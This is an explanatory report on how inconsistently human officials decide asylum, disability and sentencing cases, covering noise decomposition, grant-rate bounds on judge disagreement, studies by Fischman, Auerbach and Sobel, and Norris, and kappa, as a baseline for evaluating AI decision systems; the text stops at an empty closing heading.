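# Inconsistency in human asylum, disability and sentencing decisions as a baseline for judging AI

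## What is inconsistency in human judgment, and why compare AI with it?

Inconsistency in legal decisions means that the result of a case depends on which official decides it. Researchers have studied it most closely in three kinds of decision that governments make in large numbers: whether to grant asylum, whether to pay a disability benefit, and what sentence an offender should serve. People who say that artificial intelligence (AI) would make such decisions more or less consistent are comparing it with human officials, so they need a measure of how consistent those officials are.

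Two asylum cases from Honduras illustrate the problem. In 2014 Sandra Gutierrez and a woman known publicly only as Ana fled Tegucigalpa with their children. They sat on the parent-teacher board of a school that had tried to drive out gangs, and armed gang members had threatened to kill them. Gutierrez settled in California, where an immigration judge in San Francisco granted her asylum in 2016. Ana settled in the Southeast, where a judge in Charlotte, North Carolina, refused her claim and ordered her deportation. In *They fled danger at home to make a high-stakes bet*, a 2017 Reuters investigation, Rosenberg, Levinson and McNeill found that the San Francisco judge ordered deportation in 43% of his cases and the Charlotte judge in 89%.

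The two cases were similar but not identical. Gutierrez's lawyers argued several legal grounds, including the well-established one of family membership, saying that gangs had threatened her because of her son. Ana's lawyer relied on political opinion alone, which is harder to win on. The two courts also follow the precedents of different federal appeals courts. The Charlotte judge doubted Ana's credibility, partly because she had said in an early interview that the threats were due to money her daughter's father was sending home. So some of the gap may come from the cases and some from the judges. Separating the two would require both judges to decide the same case, which courts hardly ever arrange.

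*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, argues that similar cases should have similar outcomes, partly out of fairness to the parties. It also argues that consistency makes results predictable, which helps people settle disputes. The most important reason it gives is the rule of law, under which a person's liberty should not depend on an official's personal preferences.

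### Who decides

Most of the data come from the United States, so its asylum, disability and sentencing systems come first. Here, "decision-maker" means any person or panel that decides a case, and "grant rate" means the share of cases that a decision-maker decides in the applicant's favour.

An asylum applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. People who are not already facing deportation apply to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), where an asylum officer considers the claim. If the officer does not grant it and the applicant has no other lawful status, the case normally goes to an immigration judge, who is appointed by the attorney general and holds an adversarial hearing. For decades the officer offered every applicant an interview first. USCIS ended that practice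 in July 2026 with *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026). Officers may now refer some claims to a judge without an interview, though they still interview applicants before granting or denying asylum. Whichever side loses before the judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and the applicant can then go to a federal court of appeals. A February 2026 rule would have made summary dismissal the Board's default, but a federal judge struck down that part of it in March, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026). Few cases reach the Board. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR, 2026), which runs the immigration courts and the Board, reported that both completed a record number of cases in fiscal 2026. The courts completed nearly 974,000 cases of all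 kinds and the Board nearly 46,400, or about one Board decision for every 21 in the courts.

Disability claims go to the Social Security Administration. An adult qualifies if a medical condition prevents any substantial work and has lasted, or should last, at least a year, or will probably end in death. A disability examiner in a state agency decides first, mostly from the file and usually with a medical consultant. A claimant who loses can ask a second examiner to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to the agency's Appeals Council, and finally sue in a federal district court. Normally no government lawyer opposes the claim at the hearing, and nearly all appeals come from claimants who lost. Appeals therefore do far more to correct wrongful refusals than wrongful awards. The grant rate in this system is called the allowance rate.

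In criminal cases the trial judge usually sets the sentence, within limits fixed by the legislature that can be very wide. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge who campaigned on the issue in the 1970s, described two men without criminal records who had cashed counterfeit cheques. One got fifteen years for a cheque of $58.40, and the other got thirty days for one of $35.20. Frankel offered anecdotes like this rather than statistics, but they helped persuade Congress to pass the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The Act set up a commission to write guidelines, which give a narrow sentencing range based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory for federal judges in 2005. Either side may appeal a federal sentence, but the appeals court asks whether it was reasonable, and several different sentences can be reasonable in the same case.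 State courts, which sentence most American offenders, have their own rules.

### Bias and noise

The vocabulary for describing inconsistent judgment comes largely from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). *Noise* defines bias as the average error of a set of judgments. Bias in this statistical sense is not the same as prejudice, though prejudice can cause it. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. The book illustrates the difference with two teams of marksmen. The biased team's shots cluster tightly in the wrong place, while the noisy team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can still see how widely the shots scatter. Similarly, noise can be measured without knowing the right answer, but bias can't.

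If there is a right answer, the two combine in a simple way. Take the error of each judgment, square it and average the squares. The result, the mean squared error, obeys

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the law requires a sentence of 30 months, and three judges give 12, 24 and 36. Their errors are −18, −6 and +6 months, and the average of the squared errors, which measures total error, is 132. The mean sentence is 24 months, so bias is −6 and its square is 36. The variance of the three sentences is 96, which is noise squared. Bias squared and noise squared add up to 132. Reducing either one by a given amount lowers total error by the same amount, so Kahneman and colleagues conclude that organisations should stop treating noise as the lesser problem.

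Noise itself has parts, and separating them takes more than one case. Let the same three judges also sentence a second offender (all figures are months):

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Judge B | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Judge C | 36 | 54 | 45 |
| Case average | 24 | 40 | 32 |

The variance is 96 within case 1 and 104 within case 2, an average of 100. The system noise, which is the total noise among judges who do the same job, is the square root of that average, or 10 months.

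Part of it arises because some judges are more lenient on average than others, which is level noise. The judges' own averages differ from the overall average of 32 by −8, −5 and +13 months, and the mean of the squares is 86. The remaining 14 is pattern noise, which arises because judges weigh the cases differently whatever their general leniency. Judge A runs 8 months below average, so leniency alone would predict 16 months in case 1 and 32 in case 2. A in fact gave 12 and 36. Doing the same sum for B and C and averaging all six squared gaps gives 14 exactly. Hence

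system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

or 100 = 86 + 14. Only the squares add up: level noise is about 9.3 months and pattern noise about 3.7.

Judges A and B illustrate pattern noise. B is harsher than A in case 1 and more lenient in case 2, so neither is the stricter judge for both offenders. Pattern noise is smaller than level noise in this example, but the two were about equal in a study published in 1981, in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same sixteen imaginary offenders.

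Some pattern noise is stable, as when a judge is always hard on repeat offenders. The rest, called occasion noise, changes from day to day with tiredness, mood or the previous case. The table cannot separate the two because each judge saw each case only once. Separating them would require the judges to sentence the same cases again without recognizing them.

Asylum and disability decisions are mostly yes or no, but the same arithmetic applies if a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If 30% of the decision-makers in a pool would grant a certain claim, the variance within that case is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The chance that two randomly drawn decision-makers would disagree on it is twice that, or 42%. From here on, "inconsistency" means this probability averaged over cases.

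Kahneman and colleagues, who advocate the first equation, apply it only to predictive judgments, such as a sales forecast, where a true value exists and errors in either direction are about equally bad. They say it does not apply to evaluative judgments, and a criminal sentence is largely evaluative. An asylum decision contains a prediction about what would happen to the applicant at home, but if the claim succeeds, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. There may also be cases where the law requires no single result, and the share of such cases is the indeterminacy of the system. The second equation avoids these problems because it describes scatter and needs no true value. That is why much more of the evidence on human decisions concerns noise than error.

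### Two claims about AI

The first claim is that AI removes noise. Kahneman and colleagues argue that rules and algorithms predict better than people mainly because they are noiseless, and much less because of superior insight. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, applies this argument to public administration. He argues that algorithms eliminate noise and, to that extent, prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. He adds that they may also reduce bias because they use no mental shortcuts, but concedes that they can perpetuate discrimination through the data they start from or through what officials ask them to predict.

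Sunstein's main example is bail. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), he relies on work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges with an algorithm that predicts which defendants are risky to release. They estimate that the strictest judges could prevent 75.8% more crime while jailing the same number of people, if they chose the right people. Sunstein attributes the gap both to noise and to a bias towards giving the current offence too much weight. The result is impressive, but bail suits the argument unusually well because predictions can be checked against whether released defendants commit crimes. Asylum, disability and sentencing decisions seldom have an outcome that can be used to check them.

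Whether AI is free of noise also depends on the system. A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same input, but that input often comes from a person, such as the officer who interviews an applicant and writes up the interview. Two officers may write up the same applicant differently. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do not always give the same answer to the same input.

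That leads to the opposite claim, that AI brings its own arbitrariness, because the outcome may now depend on which model an agency bought. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compared the judgments of four language models using kappa, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Every pair of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on text where the answer was clear, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. The models disagreed much as judges A and B do in the table, with no one model consistently the most cautious. In a task closer to disability claims, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) had experts and models assess people with neurodevelopmental disorders. For both groups, the ratings of how well a person functioned had no statistically significant relation to the decisions about long-term assistance.

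Settling either claim requires measuring human inconsistency as well as the AI's. *Not Self-Decidable* also reports that when clinicians tested the fifth edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, their kappa was below 0.40 on nine diagnoses. A kappa of 0.3 between two models may therefore be ordinary, although the cases and task were different, so the figures do not show that models match clinicians. The first claim also depends on how much the human judges disagree. A perfectly repeatable system would remove 100 units of squared noise from the three judges above, but none from three judges who already agreed.

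Intuition is a poor substitute for measuring how much expert judgments vary. Kahneman and colleagues had underwriters at an insurance company price the same risks independently. Most of the company's executives expected two quotes to differ by 10% or less, and 828 senior executives from various industries gave the same typical answer about expert judgment in general. The median difference between two underwriters' quotes was 55%. A debate about AI that rests on assumptions about judges and examiners could be wrong by a similar factor, in either direction. It needs a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of the existing human process on cases like those the AI would decide. Coglianese and Lai (2022) similarly argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that officials should ask whether a system would demonstrably improve on the status quo, which has faults of its own, rather than whether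 it is perfect.

### Agreement is not correctness

A baseline for consistency does not measure the quality of decisions. If the law requires 30 months in case 1, as supposed earlier, a machine that always gives 24 months has no noise and a squared error of 36, far better than the judges' 132. A machine that always gives 10 months also has no noise, but its squared error is 400. Anyone who measured only consistency would score the two machines the same.

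If the law requires one result in a yes-or-no decision and two officials disagree, one of them must be wrong. So if two officials drawn at random disagree in 20% of such cases, at least 10% of all their decisions are errors. The error rate could be higher, since both officials may be wrong when they agree. An official who disagrees with most others may also be right. When Kahneman and colleagues analysed the 208 judges, they treated the average sentence in each case as the just one, but they said this assumption was false because a judge who departs from the average may be correcting an injustice.

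The American immigration courts now provide a large-scale example. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks federal records, reports a grant rate of 5.5% in June 2026, down from more than 50% earlier in the Biden presidency. At a rate of 50%, two judges drawn at random could disagree in as many as half of all cases. At 5.5%, they can disagree in about one case in ten at most, because nearly every claim is refused. The maximum rate of disagreement has therefore fallen by four-fifths, whether or not the judges are reading claims more accurately. Part of the change comes from new judges replacing old ones, but of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share at the end than at the start. The mix of claims and the law may also have changed in those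 years. If neither changed enough to account for the shift, then many of these judges were wrong in 2021 or are wrong now, and we cannot tell which from how often they agree with one another.

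## What can judges' grant rates reveal about how often they disagree?

Most asylum, disability and sentencing cases have a single decision-maker at each stage, so the records show each judge's grant rate but not what a colleague would have decided in the same case. If a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, every judge gets a similar mix of strong and weak cases, and a large gap between two grant rates must come from the judges. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey found that the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants assigned to that judge by chance, and the most lenient 33.6% (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, 2025). Given the same defendants, those two judges would have disagreed about at least 24 in every 100.

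Equal grant rates show far less about disagreement than unequal ones do. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case, disagree on every case, or, if both toss coins, disagree half the time. Disagreement between equally lenient judges is pattern noise, which does not affect their average grant rates. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) shows that grant rates still confine the level of inconsistency to a range, though they do not determine it exactly.

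### The range for two judges

Imagine that two judges decide the same large set of cases without conferring. Call their grant rates p1 and p2, and let a be the share of cases that both would grant. The first judge alone grants p1 − a of the cases and the second alone grants p2 − a, so

disagreement = p1 + p2 − 2a

The court's records supply p1 and p2 but not a. Still, a has limits. Both judges cannot grant more cases than the stricter one does, so a is at most the smaller of the two rates, and disagreement is at least the difference between them. At the other extreme the judges' grants overlap as little as possible. If the rates add up to less than 100%, there may be no overlap at all, and disagreement can reach p1 + p2. If they add up to more than 100%, at least p1 + p2 − 1 of the cases must overlap, and disagreement can reach only 2 − p1 − p2. Therefore

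|p1 − p2| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of p1 + p2 and 2 − p1 − p2

Fischman illustrates this with judges who grant 20% and 35% of cases. They must disagree in at least 15% of cases and can disagree in at most 55%. (A draft of the article gives the maximum as 45%, but that is the share of cases both judges would refuse when their grants do not overlap.)

The true figure is 15% only if the second, more lenient judge would grant every case the first would, an assumption called monotonicity. Studies that use differences between judges as a natural experiment commonly make this assumption, for instance to estimate how detention before trial affects a defendant's later life. Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies of this general design. In their model of bail, a judge estimates how likely a defendant is to misbehave before trial and detains anyone above a personal threshold. Monotonicity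 holds if all judges make the same estimates and differ only in their thresholds. It can fail if they have different information or interpret it differently. Judges A and B in the sentencing table above violate it because each was harsher than the other in one case.

In *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023) devised a joint statistical test of monotonicity and the assumption that a judge affects later outcomes only through the decision under study. They also proposed weaker assumptions under which such research can still give valid results. But the lower bound is an exact measure of disagreement only if monotonicity holds for every pair of judges, which the weaker assumptions do not guarantee.

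US Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so we can compare how often they disagree with the range their voting rates allow. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Given only those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. Fischman reports that they actually disagreed in 41%, which is much nearer the minimum but still about a quarter above it. However, one pair of justices is weak evidence about immigration judges.

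### Courts with many judges

For a larger court, the lower bound on inconsistency is the average gap between grant rates over all pairs of judges. Fischman's hypothetical court has seven judges with rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%. They form 21 pairs, with an average gap of 21 percentage points.

The upper bound is harder to find because not every pair of judges can be opposites. If one judge grants half of the cases and a second grants the other half, a third cannot be the opposite of both. We can find the bound by counting the disagreeing pairs in each case. If k of J judges would grant a claim, k × (J − k) of the J × (J − 1)/2 pairs disagree about it. The average number of disagreeing pairs is highest when the grants are spread as evenly as possible across cases. In the seven-judge court the rates add up to 230%, or 2.3 grants per case. Spread evenly, 70% of the cases would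 get two grants and 30% would get three. A case with two grants has 10 disagreeing pairs and a case with three has 12, so on average at most 10.6 of the 21 pairs disagree, or 50.5%.

With a large number of judges the calculation becomes simple. If p is the average grant rate, the most evenly spread grants give every case a share p of the judges in its favour, and the upper bound approaches

2p(1 − p)

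The limits given earlier for the immigration courts, a half and later about a tenth, come from this formula. At an average grant rate of 10%, the bound is 18% however the judges reason, because there are too few grants to disagree about. TRAC reports a national asylum grant rate of 32% for the end of Joe Biden's presidency, which gives a bound of about 44%. The bound is symmetrical, so judges in a court that grants nearly every claim must also rarely disagree.

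An even spread of grants could occur even though lawyers generally think they can tell a strong case from a weak one, because only some disputes reach a judge. Fischman points to an economic theory of litigation in which the parties settle the clearest disputes, leaving cases whose chances are all about the same. Judges might then agree on how to rank all possible disputes but not on how to rank the ones before them. Asylum claims do not settle, but where asylum officers screen affirmative claims (those from people not already facing deportation), they remove many of the strongest before a judge sees them.

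### Chinese asylum claims in New York

Fischman applied the bounds to immigration court records from 2003. To make the judges' cases comparable, he used only affirmative claims by Chinese applicants in the New York court that year, 2,593 in all. Twenty-seven judges had each decided at least 50 of these claims. Their grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%, so a few eccentric judges do not explain the gap. The bounds imply that two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims. Allowing for chance variation with a 99% confidence interval lowers the minimum to 26.6%.

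These figures come from a draft of the 2014 article, in which Fischman warns of problems with his use of the bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by repeatedly resampling the data. He expected the results to change little, but the 26.6% depends on the bootstrap and may differ in the published version. The 28.8% and 51.7% are calculated by taking each judge's observed rate as exact, and a rough check supports them. If 27 rates were spaced evenly from 2% to 89%, pairs of them would differ by about 31 points on average, and the upper bound for 27 judges with an average grant rate near one half is just under 52%.

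The spread also does not seem to be an accident of small caseloads in a single year. TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* covers 24,164 decisions on Chinese claims by 34 New York judges, an average of about 700 each. Their denial rates still ranged from 7.3% to 92.8%.

### How many decisions must be wrong?

Grant rates also set a minimum for error, meaning decisions that differ from the one the law requires. The minimum depends on the level of indeterminacy. Suppose the law requires a grant in a share g of cases and leaves a share u open. A judge who is never wrong must then have a grant rate between g and g + u. A judge with a lower rate has wrongly refused at least the shortfall, and one with a higher rate has wrongly granted at least the excess. Nobody knows g, so Fischman uses whichever value produces the fewest errors across the court. Repeating this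 for each possible u traces what he calls the indeterminacy-error curve. For the seven-judge court, with equal caseloads, the curve passes through these points:

| Cases with no single right result | Minimum share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

The first row assumes that every case has one right result, and errors are fewest if the law requires granting 30% of cases, the median judge's rate. The last row is based on the judges with the lowest and highest grant rates, 10% and 60%. If neither is ever wrong, the law must leave at least half of the cases open to either result.

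If every claim had one right result, at least 20% of the New York decisions were wrong. This is higher than the 14% obtained by halving the minimum rate of disagreement, because the curve uses all the judges' grant rates together. If the law left a fifth of the claims open, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. All the decisions could have been right only if the law left at least 84% of the claims open. "Law" here has to include findings of fact, since much of the variation may come from how readily a judge believes an applicant.

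The method cannot identify which point on or above the curve is the true one. If every claim had one right result, the same New York rates would be compatible with an error rate of up to 80%. The error rate could be that high only if the majority of judges were wrong in every case, which is hard to believe of a functioning court. Ruling this out still requires an assumption about the law, for example that a result nearly all the judges would reach is correct.

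### Using the details of cases

Dividing cases by type can narrow the range of possible disagreement rates. Suppose two judges each grant half of a caseload made up equally of Chinese and Haitian claims. Their overall rates would allow them to agree on every case. But if one grants 80% of the Chinese claims and 20% of the Haitian ones, and the other does the reverse, they must disagree on at least 60% of the cases in each group, and therefore on at least 60% overall.

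Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, applied this idea to affirmative asylum claims filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest immigration courts. For each of 92,218 cases, they picked another judge hearing cases on the same day, then estimated the chance that each of the two would grant the claim, given its recorded features, such as nationality and filing date. They estimated that the two judges would have disagreed in between 11.6% and 37.3% of cases.

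Court records omit most of the evidence that both judges would have seen. Auerbach and Sobel narrow the range further by assuming that evidence which makes one judge more likely to grant a claim does not make the other less likely. Then, among cases with the same recorded features, two judges disagree no more often than they would if they decided independently. For judges who grant 20% and 35% of claims, that limit is 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.35, or 41%, instead of 55%. In the asylum data, the assumption lowers the maximum from 37.3% to about 27%. Auerbach and Sobel prefer a figure of about 22%, which assumes that the unrecorded evidence contributes as much to agreement as the recorded features do. They consider this second assumption cautious because the records contain nothing about the merits of individual claims. It is plausible, but it can't be tested with records that have only one decision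 per case.

Auerbach and Sobel conclude that earlier research, including *Refugee Roulette*, exaggerated the inconsistency of the immigration courts. They are right that the gap between the two most extreme judges doesn't show how often a typical pair disagrees. But low grant rates produce some of the agreement they find. In West Los Angeles, the second-busiest court, judges granted only 8.8% of claims, so most pairs had to agree on most cases. In New York, where judges granted 55.8%, the independence calculation gives a disagreement rate of about 40%. That is well within Fischman's range, although the cases and years differ.

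### Ways the rates can mislead

Small caseloads make judges look more different than they are. If 27 judges would all grant exactly 30% of cases in the long run, and each decided 50 cases, two of them would differ by about 7 percentage points on average by chance alone. The highest and lowest would typically be about 26 points apart. The lower bound on disagreement computed from those rates would be about 7%, when it should be zero. Fischman estimated this bias with the bootstrap and subtracted it, but he cautions that the correction can be inadequate when samples are small and judges are nearly alike. Comparing only the highest and lowest rates is even worse, because the gap between them grows with the number of judges. TRAC observes that larger courts tend to have larger differences between judges and attributes this to their greater variety of backgrounds and philosophies, but some of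 the pattern would appear even if every court drew its judges from the same pool.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each judge's observed rate towards the court's average:

adjusted rate = court average + w × (observed rate − court average)

The weight w is the variance of the judges' true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the chance variance in the individual judge's rate. Suppose the court average is 30% and the judges' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. A judge who granted 50% of 50 cases has a weight of about 0.70 and an adjusted rate of 44%. With 500 cases, the weight is 0.96 and the adjusted rate is 49%. The adjusted rate is a better estimate for an individual judge, but adjusted rates vary less than true ones, so gaps calculated from them understate disagreement. The estimates also depend on the rate they are pulled towards. Auerbach and Sobel chose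 a model that pulls them towards 50% rather than the court average, to err on the side of uncertainty about whether judges agree.

The comparison also fails if assignment is not random. A court may send all unaccompanied children to one judge, or a judge may sit only on certain days. Two judges who served in different years drew from different pools of cases. Researchers look for such problems with balance tests, which compare the recorded features of each judge's cases but cannot detect differences in features that nobody recorded. When Fischman tested whether nationalities were spread evenly among the New York judges, he got a p-value of 0.06, meaning that random assignment would produce differences at least that large 6% of the time. This borderline result was one reason he limited his analysis to Chinese claims.

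Even when cases are first assigned to judges at random, later events may not be random. In Auerbach and Sobel's data, different judges presided over the first and last proceedings in 28.7% of cases. They attributed each result to the first judge because the court's reasons for reassigning cases were unknown. They also excluded defensive claims, which people make once they are facing deportation, because those applicants may know who their judge is before deciding whether to apply. They did not adjust for whether an applicant had a lawyer, because in more than a tenth of cases that was settled after the first hearing and so could depend on which judge the applicant drew.

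Fischman found that applicants were more likely to abandon or withdraw their claims when they were assigned a strict judge. Many studies discard these claims because no judge decided them. Suppose two judges receive 100 similar claims each. The first grants 50 and refuses 50. The second grants 20 and refuses 40, and the other 40 applicants withdraw. If every claim is counted, the grant rates are 50% and 20%. Leaving out the withdrawals raises the second judge's rate to 33% and shrinks the gap by almost half.

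The choice can change the grant rate substantially. In Auerbach and Sobel's data, judges granted 29.6% of claims and denied 10.3%, while the remaining 60% were withdrawn, abandoned or closed in some other way. The grant rate was therefore 29.6% of all claims but 74% of those granted or denied. Auerbach and Sobel, like Fischman, count every outcome other than a grant as "not granted", which avoids the selection problem but groups different outcomes together. Fischman notes that the "other" category includes transfers to another court and forms of relief besides asylum. Two judges can therefore count as agreeing when one would order deportation and the other would let the applicant stay on grounds other than asylum.

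### Why before-and-after comparisons usually fail

Grant rates give only a range for how often judges disagree. Fischman warns that the ranges from before and after a reform will typically overlap, in which case grant rates cannot show whether inconsistency rose or fell. Suppose two judges grant 20% and 35% of cases before training, and both grant 28% afterwards. They disagreed in between 15% and 55% of cases before the training, and disagree in between 0% and 56% after it. Disagreement may have fallen to zero. It may also have risen from 15% to 40%, if the stricter judge used to grant only cases that the other would also have granted and the two now decide independently of each other. Similarly, if an agency gave its officials an AI tool and their grant rates then converged, the rates alone would not show whether the officials had become more consistent.

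TRAC has drawn conclusions of this kind in both directions. *Latest Data from Immigration Courts* compared judges before and after a 2006 plan to improve the courts and reported that disparities between them had fallen. A decade after the plan, TRAC published *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016). Differences in judges' grant rates are worth tracking because, if the case mix stays the same, they show whether the judges' leniency is converging. But they give only a lower bound on how often judges disagree and don't show how far the actual rate is above it.

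The ranges stop overlapping if grant rates move far enough towards 0% or 100%. New York's minimum inconsistency in 2003 was 28.8%. If the average grant rate there had later fallen below about 16%, the new maximum would have been lower than that minimum. Inconsistency would then certainly have fallen, simply because the judges were refusing so many claims.

A more precise estimate requires evidence about which cases the judges would decide the same way. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) suggests measuring disagreement in settings where several decision-makers ruled on the same cases, and using that to set plausible limits on disagreement elsewhere. This works only if decision-makers in those settings disagree roughly as often as judges who sit alone.

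## What happens when several people decide the same case?

When two judges decide the same claims, researchers can simply count how often they agree. They can also separate how lenient each judge is from which claims each judge thinks are strongest. Let v be the share of cases in which the generally stricter judge grants and the more lenient one refuses. Then

disagreement = |p1 − p2| + 2v

The gap between the two grant rates is the lower bound from the previous section, and v is zero if monotonicity holds. For example, Justices Thomas and Ginsburg had liberal voting rates 33 points apart but disagreed in 41% of cases, so Thomas must have cast the more liberal vote in about 4% of cases.

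If two judges are equally lenient, the gap disappears and all their disagreement comes from v. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for researchers who use differences between judges as natural experiments, points out that monotonicity would require two such judges to make identical decisions. The manual adds that these studies rarely have data in which several people decided the same case. Such data come from four main sources:

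| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage review | Real decisions by two judges, one after the other | The later judge sees only the cases that the earlier one let through, and may know more about them |
| Panels | Every member's vote on the same real case | Members influence each other |
| Re-decided files | A fresh decision on a real file | The file may omit what the original decision-maker saw or heard |
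| Written hypothetical cases | Many people deciding identical facts | Nobody's liberty or income depends on the answer |

Having several people decide the same file works well for disability claims, because examiners work mostly from paper. It works less well for asylum, because a judge's belief in an applicant may depend on the hearing. Hypothetical cases, such as those Partridge and Eldridge gave to 50 federal judges in a 1974 sentencing experiment, make the comparison cleanest. But Auerbach and Sobel warn that such cases may not resemble an official's real caseload, and that officials may know the expected answer and still behave differently at work.

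### A second judge as a check on the first

Canada's Federal Court reviews the Immigration and Refugee Board's refusals of refugee claims. One judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, a judge, usually a different one, holds a full hearing and decides whether the Board acted reasonably. The court assigns cases at both stages by schedule, without looking at their contents, so the assignment is close to random.

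*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) analysed reviews from 1995 to 2012. Judges approved 14% of applications in the first round and 44% of those that reached the second, so about 6% succeeded overall. Four judges approved fewer than 5% in the first round, while one approved 70%. *Thursday Thinkpiece* (Rehaag, 2013) drew on more than 23,000 applications from 2005 to 2010 and also concluded that outcomes too often depended on the judge. Rehaag considered first-round inconsistency the larger problem because it affects far more applicants.

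Norris's model gives each claim a strength, a single number for how the court's judges would rate it on average. Each judge has a threshold, which is higher for stricter judges. When a judge reads a claim, he or she perceives its strength with some error, and approves it if

strength > threshold + error

"Error" here means a departure from the judges' average view of the claim, not necessarily a mistake of law. If the errors are always zero, monotonicity holds. Larger errors make a judge less predictable. Suppose the approval threshold is 2 and a claim has a strength of 2.3. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 will almost always approve it. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 will approve it only 62% of the time, but will also approve some claims well below the threshold. The two judges could still have the same approval rate.

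If two judges each approve 15% of applications, the second round, a full hearing, can show which one makes smaller errors, because that judge sends stronger claims forward and more of them should succeed. After adjusting for the second judge's leniency and for small samples, Norris found that among judges who approved about 15%, the share of approved claims that succeeded ranged from 38% to 48%.

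A similar comparison works for the judges who hold the full hearings. Claims that a strict colleague let through should be stronger on average than those a lenient colleague let through. A judge who can tell stronger claims from weaker ones will therefore approve a larger share of the strict colleague's claims, while one who decides at random will approve the same share of both.

These comparisons rank judges with similar approval rates. To estimate the size of every judge's errors, Norris had to assume particular distributions for the errors and for the strength of claims. He also assumed that deciding late in the week or holding a hearing at noon could change a judge's threshold without changing the size of the errors. His results were similar when he left out the timing but depended on the assumed distributions.

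The median judge's first-round errors had a standard deviation of 1.08, slightly larger than the standard deviation of claim strength, which was 1. Norris estimates that two judges with almost the same approval rate would disagree on 13.2% of applications, and that an equally strict colleague would refuse 57.6% of the applications an average judge approved. No two judges decided the same application in the first round, so both figures come from the model, assuming that different judges' errors are independent. If the errors instead coincide as much as the model allows, the figures fall to 3.6% and 15.2%.

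Norris also estimates that 19.4% of applicants would succeed if everyone got a full hearing, about three times the actual share. This is an extrapolation, because most of those applicants never reached a second judge.

Some of the disagreement could come from lasting differences in how judges read the law. If so, pairs of judges who share an approach should agree unusually often. Norris found no sign of such pairs and concluded that most of the errors were failures to see the merits of a claim, which would make them occasion noise. But this test could miss an approach that only one judge takes.

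### When approvals are rare

The 13.2% and the 57.6% sound contradictory, but they describe the same disagreements. Imagine that two judges consider the same 1,000 applications and each approves 115:

| | Judge B approves | Judge B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A approves | 49 | 66 | 115 |
| Judge A refuses | 66 | 819 | 885 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The judges disagree on 132 applications, or 13.2%. But B would refuse 66 of the 115 that A approves, which is 57%. Most of their agreement consists of the 819 applications that both refuse. (The example uses an approval rate of 11.5% because Norris's two averages are compatible at about that rate, not at the court's 14%. The likely reason is that he averaged over matched pairs, which excludes unusually lenient judges who have no match.)

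Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two decision-makers reach the same result, here 86.8%. Cohen's kappa adjusts that figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each kept the same approval rate but chose which claims to approve independently of the other. In the example it is 0.115² + 0.885², or 79.6%, so kappa is (0.868 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796), or 0.35. If two judges each granted half of all claims and also agreed 86.8% of the time, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.74. A low grant rate can therefore produce high percentage agreement with a low kappa. *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Norris, 2018) describes the Canadian judges as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and tossing coins.

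Auerbach and Sobel reject kappa as a measure of public institutions. They argue that judges who see the same features of a case would not decide independently, so chance agreement is a strange standard of comparison. They also note that one pair of judges can have a higher kappa than another pair while agreeing less often. An applicant is likely to want to know how likely another judge was to decide differently, and percentage agreement measures that.

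Percentage agreement alone can make a useless decision process look good. A machine that refused all 1,000 applications would agree with Judge A on 885 of them, more than Judge B does, but its kappa would be zero. Anyone comparing people with machines should therefore also report the grant rates and the share of one decision-maker's grants that another would refuse.

### The newer estimate

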